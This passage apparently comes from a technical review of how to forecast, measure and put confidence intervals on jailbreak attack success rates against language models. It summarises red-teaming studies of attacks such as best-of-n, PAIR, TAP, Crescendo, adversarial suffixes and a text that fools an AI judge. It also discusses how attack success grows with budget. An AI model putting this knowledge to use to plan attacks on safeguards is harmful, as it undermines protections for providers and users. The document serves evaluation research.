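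Biroli argues that this crossover may come from the limited number of goals in the test. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and once the attacker has broken nearly everything else, almost all the remaining failures come from that goal. Its failure probability shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, so the average across goals does too. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the goals, the crossover came at larger budgets for larger subsets, as it should if this explanation is right. If strong attacks have at least some minimum chance of breaking every possible goal, adding goals should eventually stop moving the crossover. Running the same check on the data from Halder and colleagues would help settle the disagreement.

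Under either explanation, a power law can badly underestimate attack success on a fixed list of goals at very large budgets. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues also tended to be too low. A power-law forecast is therefore more likely to overstate a model's safety than to understate it, unless some of the goals are unbreakable.

### Rare failures among many prompts

A developer may worry less about one persistent attacker than about millions of people sending different prompts, any of which might work. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%. A test of 1,000 similar prompts would probably produce none.

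In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce the harmful behaviour and kept the ten highest. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger collection is to produce the behaviour.

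In tests, forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts estimated how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to make a model reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. One reason is that each forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten points, which depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

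These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a risk may not be negligible, but often not accurate enough to rank two systems. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two attacker models would find the more dangerous prompt on the same budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always picking the more common answer would have been correct 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

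#### Measuring small probabilities directly

Developers can sometimes avoid extrapolating. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why small probabilities matter. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen at smaller budgets, but less safe after about 1,000 samples.

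They then used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with far fewer samples. They altered the target model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, and sampled from this altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a reply that is 100 times more likely under the altered model counts as one hundredth of a success. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful replies.

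With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful reply. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use it on open models but usually not on commercial ones. It also measures the risk from only one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a tester studying an attack that varies its prompts would have to sample the prompts too.

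### When forecasts fail

A simple check is to fit the forecast to the first tenth of the recorded attempts and see whether it predicts the rest. A method that fails this check should not be trusted to forecast results at ten times the recorded budget. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the goals that matter at the larger budget may be ones the attack has never achieved.

#### Goals with no recorded success

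Suppose that 100 attempts on a goal all fail. The tester cannot tell which row of this table describes the goal:

| Success probability per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

All four rows are consistent with the record, but they imply very different results at 1,000 attempts. A fitted distribution fills the gap by assuming that the unbroken goals follow the same pattern as the broken ones, which is hard to estimate if the attack has broken only a few. Two models with no recorded successes could therefore differ greatly at large budgets, and no choice of curve would show which is more robust. Even with 10,000 attempts per goal, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, so they could not test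 forecasts for larger budgets.

#### Goals that cannot be broken

If success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, every goal eventually breaks, because none has a probability of exactly zero. But real safeguards may make some goals impossible for a particular attack, for example when a filter blocks every version of the request. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a third parameter, π, for the share of unbreakable goals, which caps ASR at 1 − π.

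This can change a forecast considerably. If 20% of all goals in the worked example are unbreakable and α is still 0.4 for the others, the measured 60% means that the attack has broken three quarters of the breakable goals. After 1,000 attempts it should have broken about 90% of them, which is 72% of all goals instead of 84%.

Estimating π is the difficult part, because an unbreakable goal and one with a success probability of 1 in a million look the same after 100 attempts. Different values of π can therefore fit the data about equally well. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's tests, up to 43 of the 400 requests survived all 10,000 attempts, and even that doesn't prove they were unbreakable. Reporting forecasts for several plausible values of π is better than choosing one. If the tester can inspect the safeguards, knowing that a filter always rejects certain requests is stronger evidence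 than a fitted curve.

#### Attackers that learn

The power law's derivation requires p to stay the same across attempts, but p changes when an attacker learns. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine their prompts step by step.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) fits a different curve, a saturating exponential, to four kinds of attack, including some that optimise or refine their prompts. The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off as the attacker's budget, measured in computation, increases. It may describe the measured range well, but it doesn't follow from a model of how the attacker learns, so there is less reason to trust it beyond that range. If the tests stop before the curve has clearly bent, the data give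 little indication of where it will level off.

Testers can still forecast the effect of restarting an adaptive attacker if they count each whole run as one attempt. For example, they can fit a Beta distribution to the numbers of successful runs from ten restarts and use it to predict the results of 100.

#### Changes in the attack or the target

Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals, so changing any of these can invalidate the forecast. For example, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach an ASR of 74% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using random changes alone, but only 274 when they also used a known technique that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Even an accurate forecast for the original attack could have greatly overestimated the effort that a well-informed attacker needed.

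The target may also change before the attacker finishes. A provider can replace the model, add a filter or ban an account after repeated violations. An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts gives the provider more time to react than one who needs 100. A forecast for a commercial service holds only while the model and its safeguards stay the same.

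## Measuring run-to-run variation and deciding what to repeat

Every forecast in the last section starts from a measured success rate, and a second test of the same model would have given a different rate. Testers can reduce this variation by adding goals, repeating runs or training more attackers. These options take very different amounts of resources and reduce different parts of the error, so repeating whatever takes the fewest resources can leave the largest part of the error unchanged.

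### Three parts of the variance

The variance of a measurement is its average squared distance from the mean. It is convenient here because the variances of independent causes add up. If a tester records each attacker run as a success or a failure, the variance of the measured ASR is approximately

σ²(attacker) / A + σ²(goal) / m + σ²(run) / (m × R),

where A is the number of separately trained or tuned attackers, m is the number of goals and R is the number of runs per goal. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

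- σ²(attacker) describes how much overall success differs between attackers that somebody trained separately by the same recipe.
- σ²(goal) describes how much the chance of success differs from goal to goal.
- σ²(run) describes how much the result changes when the same attacker starts afresh on the same goal. It includes chance in the search, in the target's replies and in the judge's verdicts.

Repeating a run on an old goal reduces only the last part, while adding a new goal reduces the last two. Neither reduces the first, which matters whenever the tester wants to draw conclusions about a type of attacker and not just the one copy that training happened to produce.

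#### Estimating each part

A tester needs at least two runs per goal and at least two trained attackers to separate the parts of the variation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives simple estimators for the goal and run parts. Suppose an attacker makes two fresh runs on each of 100 goals. It succeeds both times on 19 goals, once on 22 and never on 59, so its ASR is 30%.

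1. For each goal, calculate R/(R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. This is 0.5 for the 22 goals with mixed results and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.11. That is the run variance.
2. Calculate the variance of p̂ across goals, which is about 0.157. Some of this is luck in the runs, so subtract 0.11/2 = 0.055. The remainder, about 0.10, is the goal variance.
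3. Repeat the test with other trained attackers on the same goals and calculate the variance of their overall ASRs. Subtract 0.11/200 = 0.00055, which is what luck in the runs would produce even if the attackers were identical. The remainder is the attacker variance.

With one run per goal, the tester would know only that the goal and run parts add up to 0.21. The estimate for a part can also be negative, which means the part is too small to detect with that much data.

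A shortcut for the first two parts is to run an attacker twice over the same goals. The correlation between the two lists of results estimates the share of the variance that comes from goals, which in the example is 0.10/0.21, or 48%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) ran a genetic search, which breeds prompts from a pool of stock sentences, three times on 100 harmful requests against Vicuna. The runs had an average correlation of 0.62, so goals accounted for roughly 62% of the variance and run-to-run chance for the other 38%. The first two runs alone had a correlation of 0.66, so two runs give only a rough estimate.

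#### Where the repeat starts

Repeating part of a run measures only the randomness introduced from that point on. Judging a saved reply again measures variation in the judge's verdicts. Resending a saved prompt also captures variation in the target's replies, and restarting the attacker also captures variation in its search. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 0.93 between repeated verdicts on identical replies, but only 0.62 between complete runs. Repeating only the judging would therefore have made the results look very stable and missed most of the variation.

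### More goals or more runs

Suppose a tester can afford 500 runs with the variances from the example, using one attacker that needs no training.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 goals, 1 run each | 2.0 points |
| 250 goals, 2 runs each | 2.5 points |
| 100 goals, 5 runs each | 3.5 points |
| 50 goals, 10 runs each | 4.7 points |

The third design has a standard error of √(0.10/100 + 0.11/500) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. Even unlimited runs on those 100 goals would only reduce it to 3.2 points, because 100 goals is still a small sample.

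A common mistake is to treat the 500 runs in the third design as 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 3.5. If a tester cares only about those 100 goals, the goal variance drops out and the standard error is √(0.11/500), or 1.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this mistake on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each under two prompts. The pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for conclusions about the same 99 problems. About 80% of problems gave the same result all five times, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct intervals for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

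Repeats probably help more in attack tests than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used a low temperature of 0.3 and had no attacker making its own random choices. Even so, unlimited repetition would narrow an interval only modestly, by about 21% with the correlation of 0.62 from Alotaibi and Ahmed and by 31% with the variances in the worked example.

### When repeats are worth paying for

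The table assumes that new goals are free, but somebody has to write each one and check that it is harmful, distinct and answerable. If a new goal costs c(goal) and a run costs c(run), Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses

R = √[ (σ²(run) / σ²(goal)) × (c(goal) / c(run)) ]

runs per goal. Suppose a goal costs $20 and a run costs $1. With the variances above, the formula gives about 4.7, so the tester should make five runs per goal. A budget of $2,500 then pays for 100 goals and a standard error of 3.5 points. Spending the same money on single runs would pay for 119 goals and a standard error of 4.2 points. The exact number of runs matters little, because precision changes slowly around the best value.

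Repeats are also the only way to improve precision once a tester has used every valid goal, and they are needed to estimate how success grows with more attempts. They are more valuable when two models face the same goals, because much of the variation in difficulty between goals then cancels out when the tester compares the models.

Results can vary more between repeated runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that hold spoken conversations, found this on all nine of its metrics. The same may be true of attacks on agents that act over many steps, because each step is another chance for runs to diverge. A small pilot with two or three runs per goal would show whether it is.

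### Attackers trained only once

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained three attackers by the same recipe with different random seeds. Each attacker trained against a target that was being trained to resist it. Tava tested all three on the same 26 goals against a copy of the target without that extra training. After eight of the twelve training rounds, the attackers' first attempts succeeded on 92%, 38% and 58% of goals. After the last round, they succeeded on 73%, 58% and 81%.

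Luck in each attacker's 26 attempts would give a standard deviation of at most about 10 points between attackers' rates. The observed standard deviation was 27 points at round eight, so most of the difference must come from training. By the end it was 12 points, and luck could explain much of that. When Tava drew a second set of attacks from the finished attackers, the first attacker's rate was 85% instead of 73%, with the same attacker and goals. Three attackers are too few to estimate the attacker variance precisely, but they are enough to show that it can be large.

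Adding goals doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between separately trained attackers. Suppose these attackers differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the goal and run variances are as before. With one attacker, the standard error is 10.2 points for 500 goals and still 10.0 for 10,000. Using five attackers, each with its own 100 goals, lowers it to 4.9 points with the same 500 runs.

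A tester with only one trained attacker can't detect the problem from the data, because there is no other attacker to compare it with. A confidence interval based on the 500 goals would still imply a standard error of about 2 points. Tava states that its own intervals apply only to the particular attackers it trained.

The error is especially misleading when a tester trains one attacker for each model, since an unlucky training run then looks like a robust model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training runs that collapsed and produced very poor attackers after the researchers added a reward for variety. Testing each new attacker on a model with known weaknesses would catch a failure that bad, but probably not an attacker that is merely mediocre. Using the same attacker on both models removes some of the error, because the attacker's general strength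 affects both results, but it may still happen to suit one model better than the other.

#### Searches that share one result

The same problem arises without training when a search produces a single attack to use on every goal. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, the attacker looks for one text that makes an AI judge accept worthless answers to school mathematics problems. Against GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt, 18 searches had an average success rate of 28%, with a standard deviation of 36 points between searches. Each rate came from 60 questions, and sampling error at that size accounts for at most about 6 points of the spread, so more questions would hardly have reduced it. Averaging the 18 searches brings the standard error down to about 8.5 points. Part of the spread is due to the study's use of three different attacker models.

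A single search can also determine which of two methods looks better. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tried two configurations of an automated red-teaming search with five seeds each. The first found an average of 4.6 problems per seed and the second 1.8. But one seed found 16 of the first configuration's 23 problems, and its other four seeds averaged about 1.8, the same as the second configuration.

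### Judges, seeds and rankings in The Great Pretender

In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues published the broadest of these studies of chance in ASR. They ran each of four attacks with five seeds against five small or older open models from Meta, Google and IBM. The attacks were a best-of-n attack, TAP, PAIR (in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt) and Crescendo (which escalates gradually over a conversation). Two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, served as judges, and the researchers counted a jailbreak only if all k verdicts were "harmful".

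ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten unanimous verdicts instead of one. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that a single verdict overstates success by that amount, which goes too far because requiring unanimity is a stricter standard rather than a correction. If a judge calls a reply harmful nine times out of ten, the reply has only a 35% chance of being called harmful all ten times (0.9¹⁰). Alotaibi and Ahmed instead had their judge assess each reply five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces the noise without making the standard stricter.

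The judge's temperature had the largest effect. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's ASR fell from 86% to 32% when the judge's temperature rose from 0 to 1. The drop came from less consistent judging, not a weaker attack, because the rule requires all ten verdicts to agree.

#### Ten prompts and five seeds

Changing the attack's seed moved ASR by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 points for the best-of-n attack with the larger judge. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of the 50-point change to their small evaluation set. It had ten prompts, so one changed result moves ASR by 10 points.

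With the run variance of 0.11 from the worked example, the highest and lowest of five seeds on ten goals would differ by about 24 points on average, so a spread of 20 points is unremarkable. On 100 goals, the same attack would show a spread of about 8 points. The 50-point result exceeds the roughly 37 points that even the largest possible run variance would usually produce on ten goals, so that configuration may be unusually unstable. It would be wrong to quote 50 points as the typical effect of changing a seed.

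The paper's confidence intervals don't help settle this. Its appendix calculates them from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, which gives a margin of error of at most about 1.4 points. Ten prompts and five seeds would give a margin of up to 14 points, and more once the calculation accounts for the seeds sharing the same prompts.

#### Do the rankings survive?

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the ranking of attacks is stable even though ASR is not. PAIR ranked above TAP, and TAP above best-of-n, as they changed the number of verdicts, and they report that changing the target's temperature or the seed did not alter the order either. They therefore say that researchers need not report the seed when only comparing attacks qualitatively.

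This is good evidence that large differences persist under the changes they made, but it doesn't support the general rule. The stated order leaves out Crescendo, the attack with the 54-point fall. The seeds also all use the same ten prompts, so an order that is stable across seeds could still change with different prompts. With a goal variance of 0.10, the choice of ten goals alone gives each rate a standard error of 10 points, however many seeds the tester runs. If two attacks have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and a tester tries each attack once on each of ten equally hard goals, the weaker attack has about a 41% chance of tying or winning.

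The study also didn't make the changes most likely to reverse a ranking. Both of its judges belong to the same family. Nguyen and colleagues, who reversed the order of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts, also compared three very different judges on eight attacks. Translating requests into rare languages ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. The same attack ranked last, at 2.7%, under a judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. A stable ranking of attacks is also only weak evidence that a ranking of target models would be stable, because the models' scores may be much closer together.

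### A stable result from SALSA

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026) seems to show that chance hardly matters. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small generator on 1,686 known adversarial suffixes. They drew 100 new suffixes for each of 100 requests and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On a Llama 2 model, ASR averaged 98.6% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A single run of the same test, reported in the paper's main results, gave 96%.

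The five seeds changed only which suffixes the generator produced. The trained generator and the requests stayed the same, so the 1.1 points include no attacker variance or goal variance. Rajput and Subramanyam state that they kept the generator fixed. They also mention that generators of this type are sensitive to how training goes, which suggests that a second training run could have changed the result by more than a new seed did.

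The spread is small partly because the rate is close to 100%. If the attack had a 98.6% chance of succeeding on every request in each run, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, almost exactly what they found. With 15 suffixes per request instead of 100, the attack succeeded on 48% of requests, and the standard deviation at that rate could be as high as 5 points. Tava's three attackers show the same effect. At the end of training, their success rates differed by up to 23 points on the first attempt, but all reached 100% within eight. A tester who wants to measure variation between attackers or seeds should choose a budget at which success is well away from both 0% and 100%.

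### The bias from picking the best attack

Testers who repeat tests may also be tempted to report only the highest result, which overstates the success rate. Suppose a tester measures ten attacks independently on 100 goals each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, or about 26%. If an identical model faces only two of these attacks, the higher rate will average about 22%, so the first model will look 4 points weaker.

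The same thing happens when a tester keeps the best seed, prompt template or training checkpoint. Tava's first attacker reached 92% at round eight but 73% or 85% at the end, depending on the set of attacks. A tester who picked the checkpoint with the highest score on those 26 goals would have selected partly for luck.

The remedy is to choose the attack on one part of the data and measure it on another. In the example, the tester could pick the winner using 50 goals and report its success on the other 50. The expected result is then the correct 20%, but the standard error rises to 5.7 points because only 50 goals are left to measure on. Running the chosen attack on 100 new goals would bring the standard error back to 4 points. In the study of mock tool calls, each search picks its best text on 20 questions, and the researchers measure that text on 60 others. The measurement needs new goals,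 not just new runs, because an attack can suit the goals used to choose it.

Splitting the data removes only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Some attacks really are better than others, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found differences too large for luck on 100 requests to produce. They ran PAIR in nine configurations against a small Mistral model. The best succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, compared with an average of 39.7%. For an attack that teaches the model a secret code, the best of 36 configurations reached 81% and the average was 15.9%.

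They argue that the best figure overstates typical performance, but the average is a poor guide to the threat because it includes many settings that almost never work, and an attacker who has found the 81% setting will use it. To compare models, the tester can try the same list of configurations on each, choose the best one for each model on one set of goals, and report that configuration's success on another set.

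## Putting intervals on a difference between models

A tester can use the standard error of a success rate to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The method should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, and its coverage is the share of tests in which the range actually does. In attack tests, the usual methods often have coverage below 95%, mainly because robust models have success rates close to zero and because repeated runs share goals and attackers.

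### An interval for one model

The textbook interval for a rate p̂ measured on n independent goals is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n].

This formula estimates the error in the measured rate from that rate itself, which works badly near 0% and 100%. If no attack succeeds, the interval is 0% ± 0, as if the tester had proved that the model can't be broken. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 100 goals has a 13% chance of recording no successes. Mainly for this reason, the textbook interval for such a test contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

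Textbook intervals are least reliable for rates near zero, but they can also fall short at other rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests whose true rates lay anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions per test, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already warned that the usual rules for when the textbook interval is safe can't be trusted.

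The Wilson interval corrects most of this. It contains every true rate that is compatible with the measured one, and it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the measurement. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number of successes or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number or more.

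| Successes on 100 goals | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 30 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 21.2% to 40.0% |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually somewhat wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and Brown and colleagues make similar recommendations for small samples. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, already uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0% or 100%.

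#### When no attack succeeds

A tester who records no successes usually wants an upper bound on the true rate. If the rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Surgeons use the same approximation for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it when there are more than 30 patients.

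The difficulty is choosing n. Suppose a tester runs an attack ten times on each of 72 scenarios and none of the 720 runs succeeds. The bound is 0.4% with n = 720 and 4.1% with n = 72. The 0.4% bound is valid for the average success rate on those 72 scenarios if the runs are independent, but it is too low for other scenarios of the same kind. If the attack always worked on 3% of such scenarios, there would be an 11% chance that a random 72 included none of them, and more runs on those 72 would not reveal the weakness.

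The true bound for new scenarios may lie between the two figures, because runs on one scenario usually give some independent evidence. But a tester can't estimate how much when no attack has succeeded, so 4.1% is the safe figure. A tester who wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests for early medical trials. At 99% confidence, the bound for 72 scenarios is 6.2%.

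The same reasoning applies to an attack that has succeeded in every trial. If a prompt succeeds five times out of five, the exact 95% interval for its success probability still goes down to 48%. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that, when every attempt succeeds, it takes six attempts to push the lower limit above one half.

### Comparing two models on the same goals

The usual starting point for comparing models is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population and asks how far the result would have moved with a different sample. If two models faced separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they face the same questions, the tester can do better by calculating the difference on each question and analysing those differences. The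 standard error is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. When both models find the same questions hard, r is positive and the interval shrinks at no extra cost.

This also works for adaptive attacks, because a goal that is hard to achieve against one model is often hard to achieve against the other, even though the prompts differ.

#### A worked comparison

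Suppose a tester runs an attacker from scratch five times on each of 200 goals, against both model A and model B. The attacker succeeds in 30% of runs against A and 22% against B.

1. For each goal, subtract model B's success rate from model A's. If three of five runs succeed against A and one of five against B, the difference is 0.4.
2. Average the 200 differences, which gives 8 points.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 0.40 in this example, and divide it by √200. The standard error is 2.8 points.
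4. Multiply by 1.96. The interval is 8 ± 5.5 points, or 2.5 to 13.5.

The tester can conclude that model A is easier to attack with this attacker on goals of this kind, but not that the gap is close to 8 points.

Treating all 1,000 runs per model as independent, a mistake discussed in the previous section, would give an interval of 8 ± 3.8 points, which is too narrow. Ignoring the pairing makes the interval too wide. If the per-goal success rates have standard deviations of 0.35 for model A and 0.31 for model B, an unpaired analysis of the same data gives 8 ± 6.5 points.

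#### How much does pairing help?

The per-goal rates in this example have a correlation of only about 0.27, so pairing helps modestly. It can help much more when the models are similar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference between two models must be for a test of 164 programming problems to detect it. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

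Wang found that, after pairing, the variation between a model's repeated answers was typically larger than the remaining variation between questions. Averaging over repeats is therefore particularly useful in paired tests. The worked example shows the same pattern if the run variances are 0.11 for model A and 0.09 for model B. With one run per goal, randomness between runs would contribute 0.20 to the variance of the per-goal differences, and variation across goals in the true difference between the models would contribute 0.12.

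Pairing may help less in attack tests than in programming tests, because developers train their models to resist different things. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, one scenario was by far the easiest to break on Claude Opus, and a different one was by far the easiest on Gemini. If most goals differed between models in this way, r could be zero or even negative. The paired interval would then be no narrower than the unpaired one, but it would still be correct.

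#### Differences between very low rates

When both rates are near zero, most per-goal differences are zero and the paired interval becomes unreliable in the same way as the textbook interval. In simulations of small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below its target. They recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results.

A simpler option is Newcombe's hybrid interval, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. Suppose attacks succeed on 6 of 100 goals against one model and none against the other. The Wilson intervals are 2.8% to 12.5% and 0% to 3.7%. The lower limit of the difference is

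6 − √[(6 − 2.8)² + (3.7 − 0)²], or about 1.1 points,

and the corresponding upper limit is 12.5 points. This version ignores the pairing, so it will usually be slightly too wide.

### Clustered errors, the bootstrap and hierarchical models

The four steps above assume that every goal has the same number of runs and that the goals are unrelated. Real test sets often don't meet these assumptions, because some goals have fewer runs or several are variants of one request, like the 24 near-identical requests in AdvBench. Three methods can handle these problems, each suited to different situations.

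#### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors are the quickest method. The tester groups related results into clusters, adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares each total, and sums the squares. The tester then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of results to get the standard error. The standard error grows if results within a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, because their deviations accumulate. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, which leaves the standard error close to the ordinary one.

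The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three question sets, it multiplied the standard errors by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05. The largest increase came from a reading test with many questions about each passage. In the worked example, using goals as the clusters gives almost exactly the same ± 5.5 points. If some of the 200 goals were variants of the same request, the tester should put all the runs on those variants into one cluster.

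#### Resampling goals

The bootstrap simulates repeating the test. A program draws 200 goals at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some goals appear more than once and others not at all. For each goal drawn, it includes all of both models' runs, then recalculates the difference between the models. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

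Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages in large tests, where a formula gives the same answer. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a difference in ASR@k or in the median number of attempts before success. It must resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples questions rather than the several paraphrases of each question. The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when there are no successes, because every resample also has a success rate of zero.

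Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%.

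Qiu got closer to 95% by borrowing information from other data. If each cluster holds m results with a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Results from separate templates gave a ρ of 0.74, so the ordinary interval needed to be about 2.8 times as wide. For the success rate of a single attempt, widening the interval raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests with several problems per template. For success within 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. A correction that works for single attempts may therefore not work for success within k attempts (ASR@k).

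#### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model assumes that each goal or cluster has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a common distribution, which the model estimates from all the data. An estimate based on a few runs moves towards the overall average, because an extreme result from so little data is probably partly luck. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends such models when some tasks have far fewer items than others. In an attack test, they would suit a comparison across ten kinds of harm when two have only five goals each.

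In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with small clustered tests, a hierarchical Bayesian model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. On data that didn't match its assumptions about typical performance, the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the standard formulas.

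For 200 unrelated goals with equal numbers of runs, all three methods should give similar answers, so the simple calculation is enough. With fewer than about 30 clusters, a hierarchical model is probably worth the extra work. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles paired results, clustered results and comparisons of many models. According to its documentation, every method in it is decades old.

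### Adding variation between attackers

The interval of ± 5.5 points applies to only one attacker. A second attacker trained the same way could be much stronger or weaker (see the previous section), and testing on more goals would not reveal this.

Suppose the tester trains three separate attackers for each model, and the three success rates against each model have a standard deviation of 6 points. The average rates are still 30% and 22%. The standard error of the difference is now

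6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 4.9 points.

Three attackers per model also give a poor estimate of how much attackers vary. To allow for this, the tester replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The interval becomes 8 ± 13.6 points, or −5.6 to 21.6. It includes zero, so the tester can no longer conclude that model A is weaker.

If all the attackers used the same goals, this calculation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of goals. Including it raises the standard error to about 5.7 points but leaves the interval almost unchanged, because the multiplier falls to about 2.4. The multiplier falls because the poorly estimated attacker variance now makes up a smaller share of the total error.

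Training ten attackers for each model would reduce the attacker part to about ± 5.6 points. Another option is to use the same three attackers on both models and analyse the difference for each attacker. This removes variation in the attackers' general strength, but with only three differences the multiplier rises to 4.3. The interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 3.2 points.

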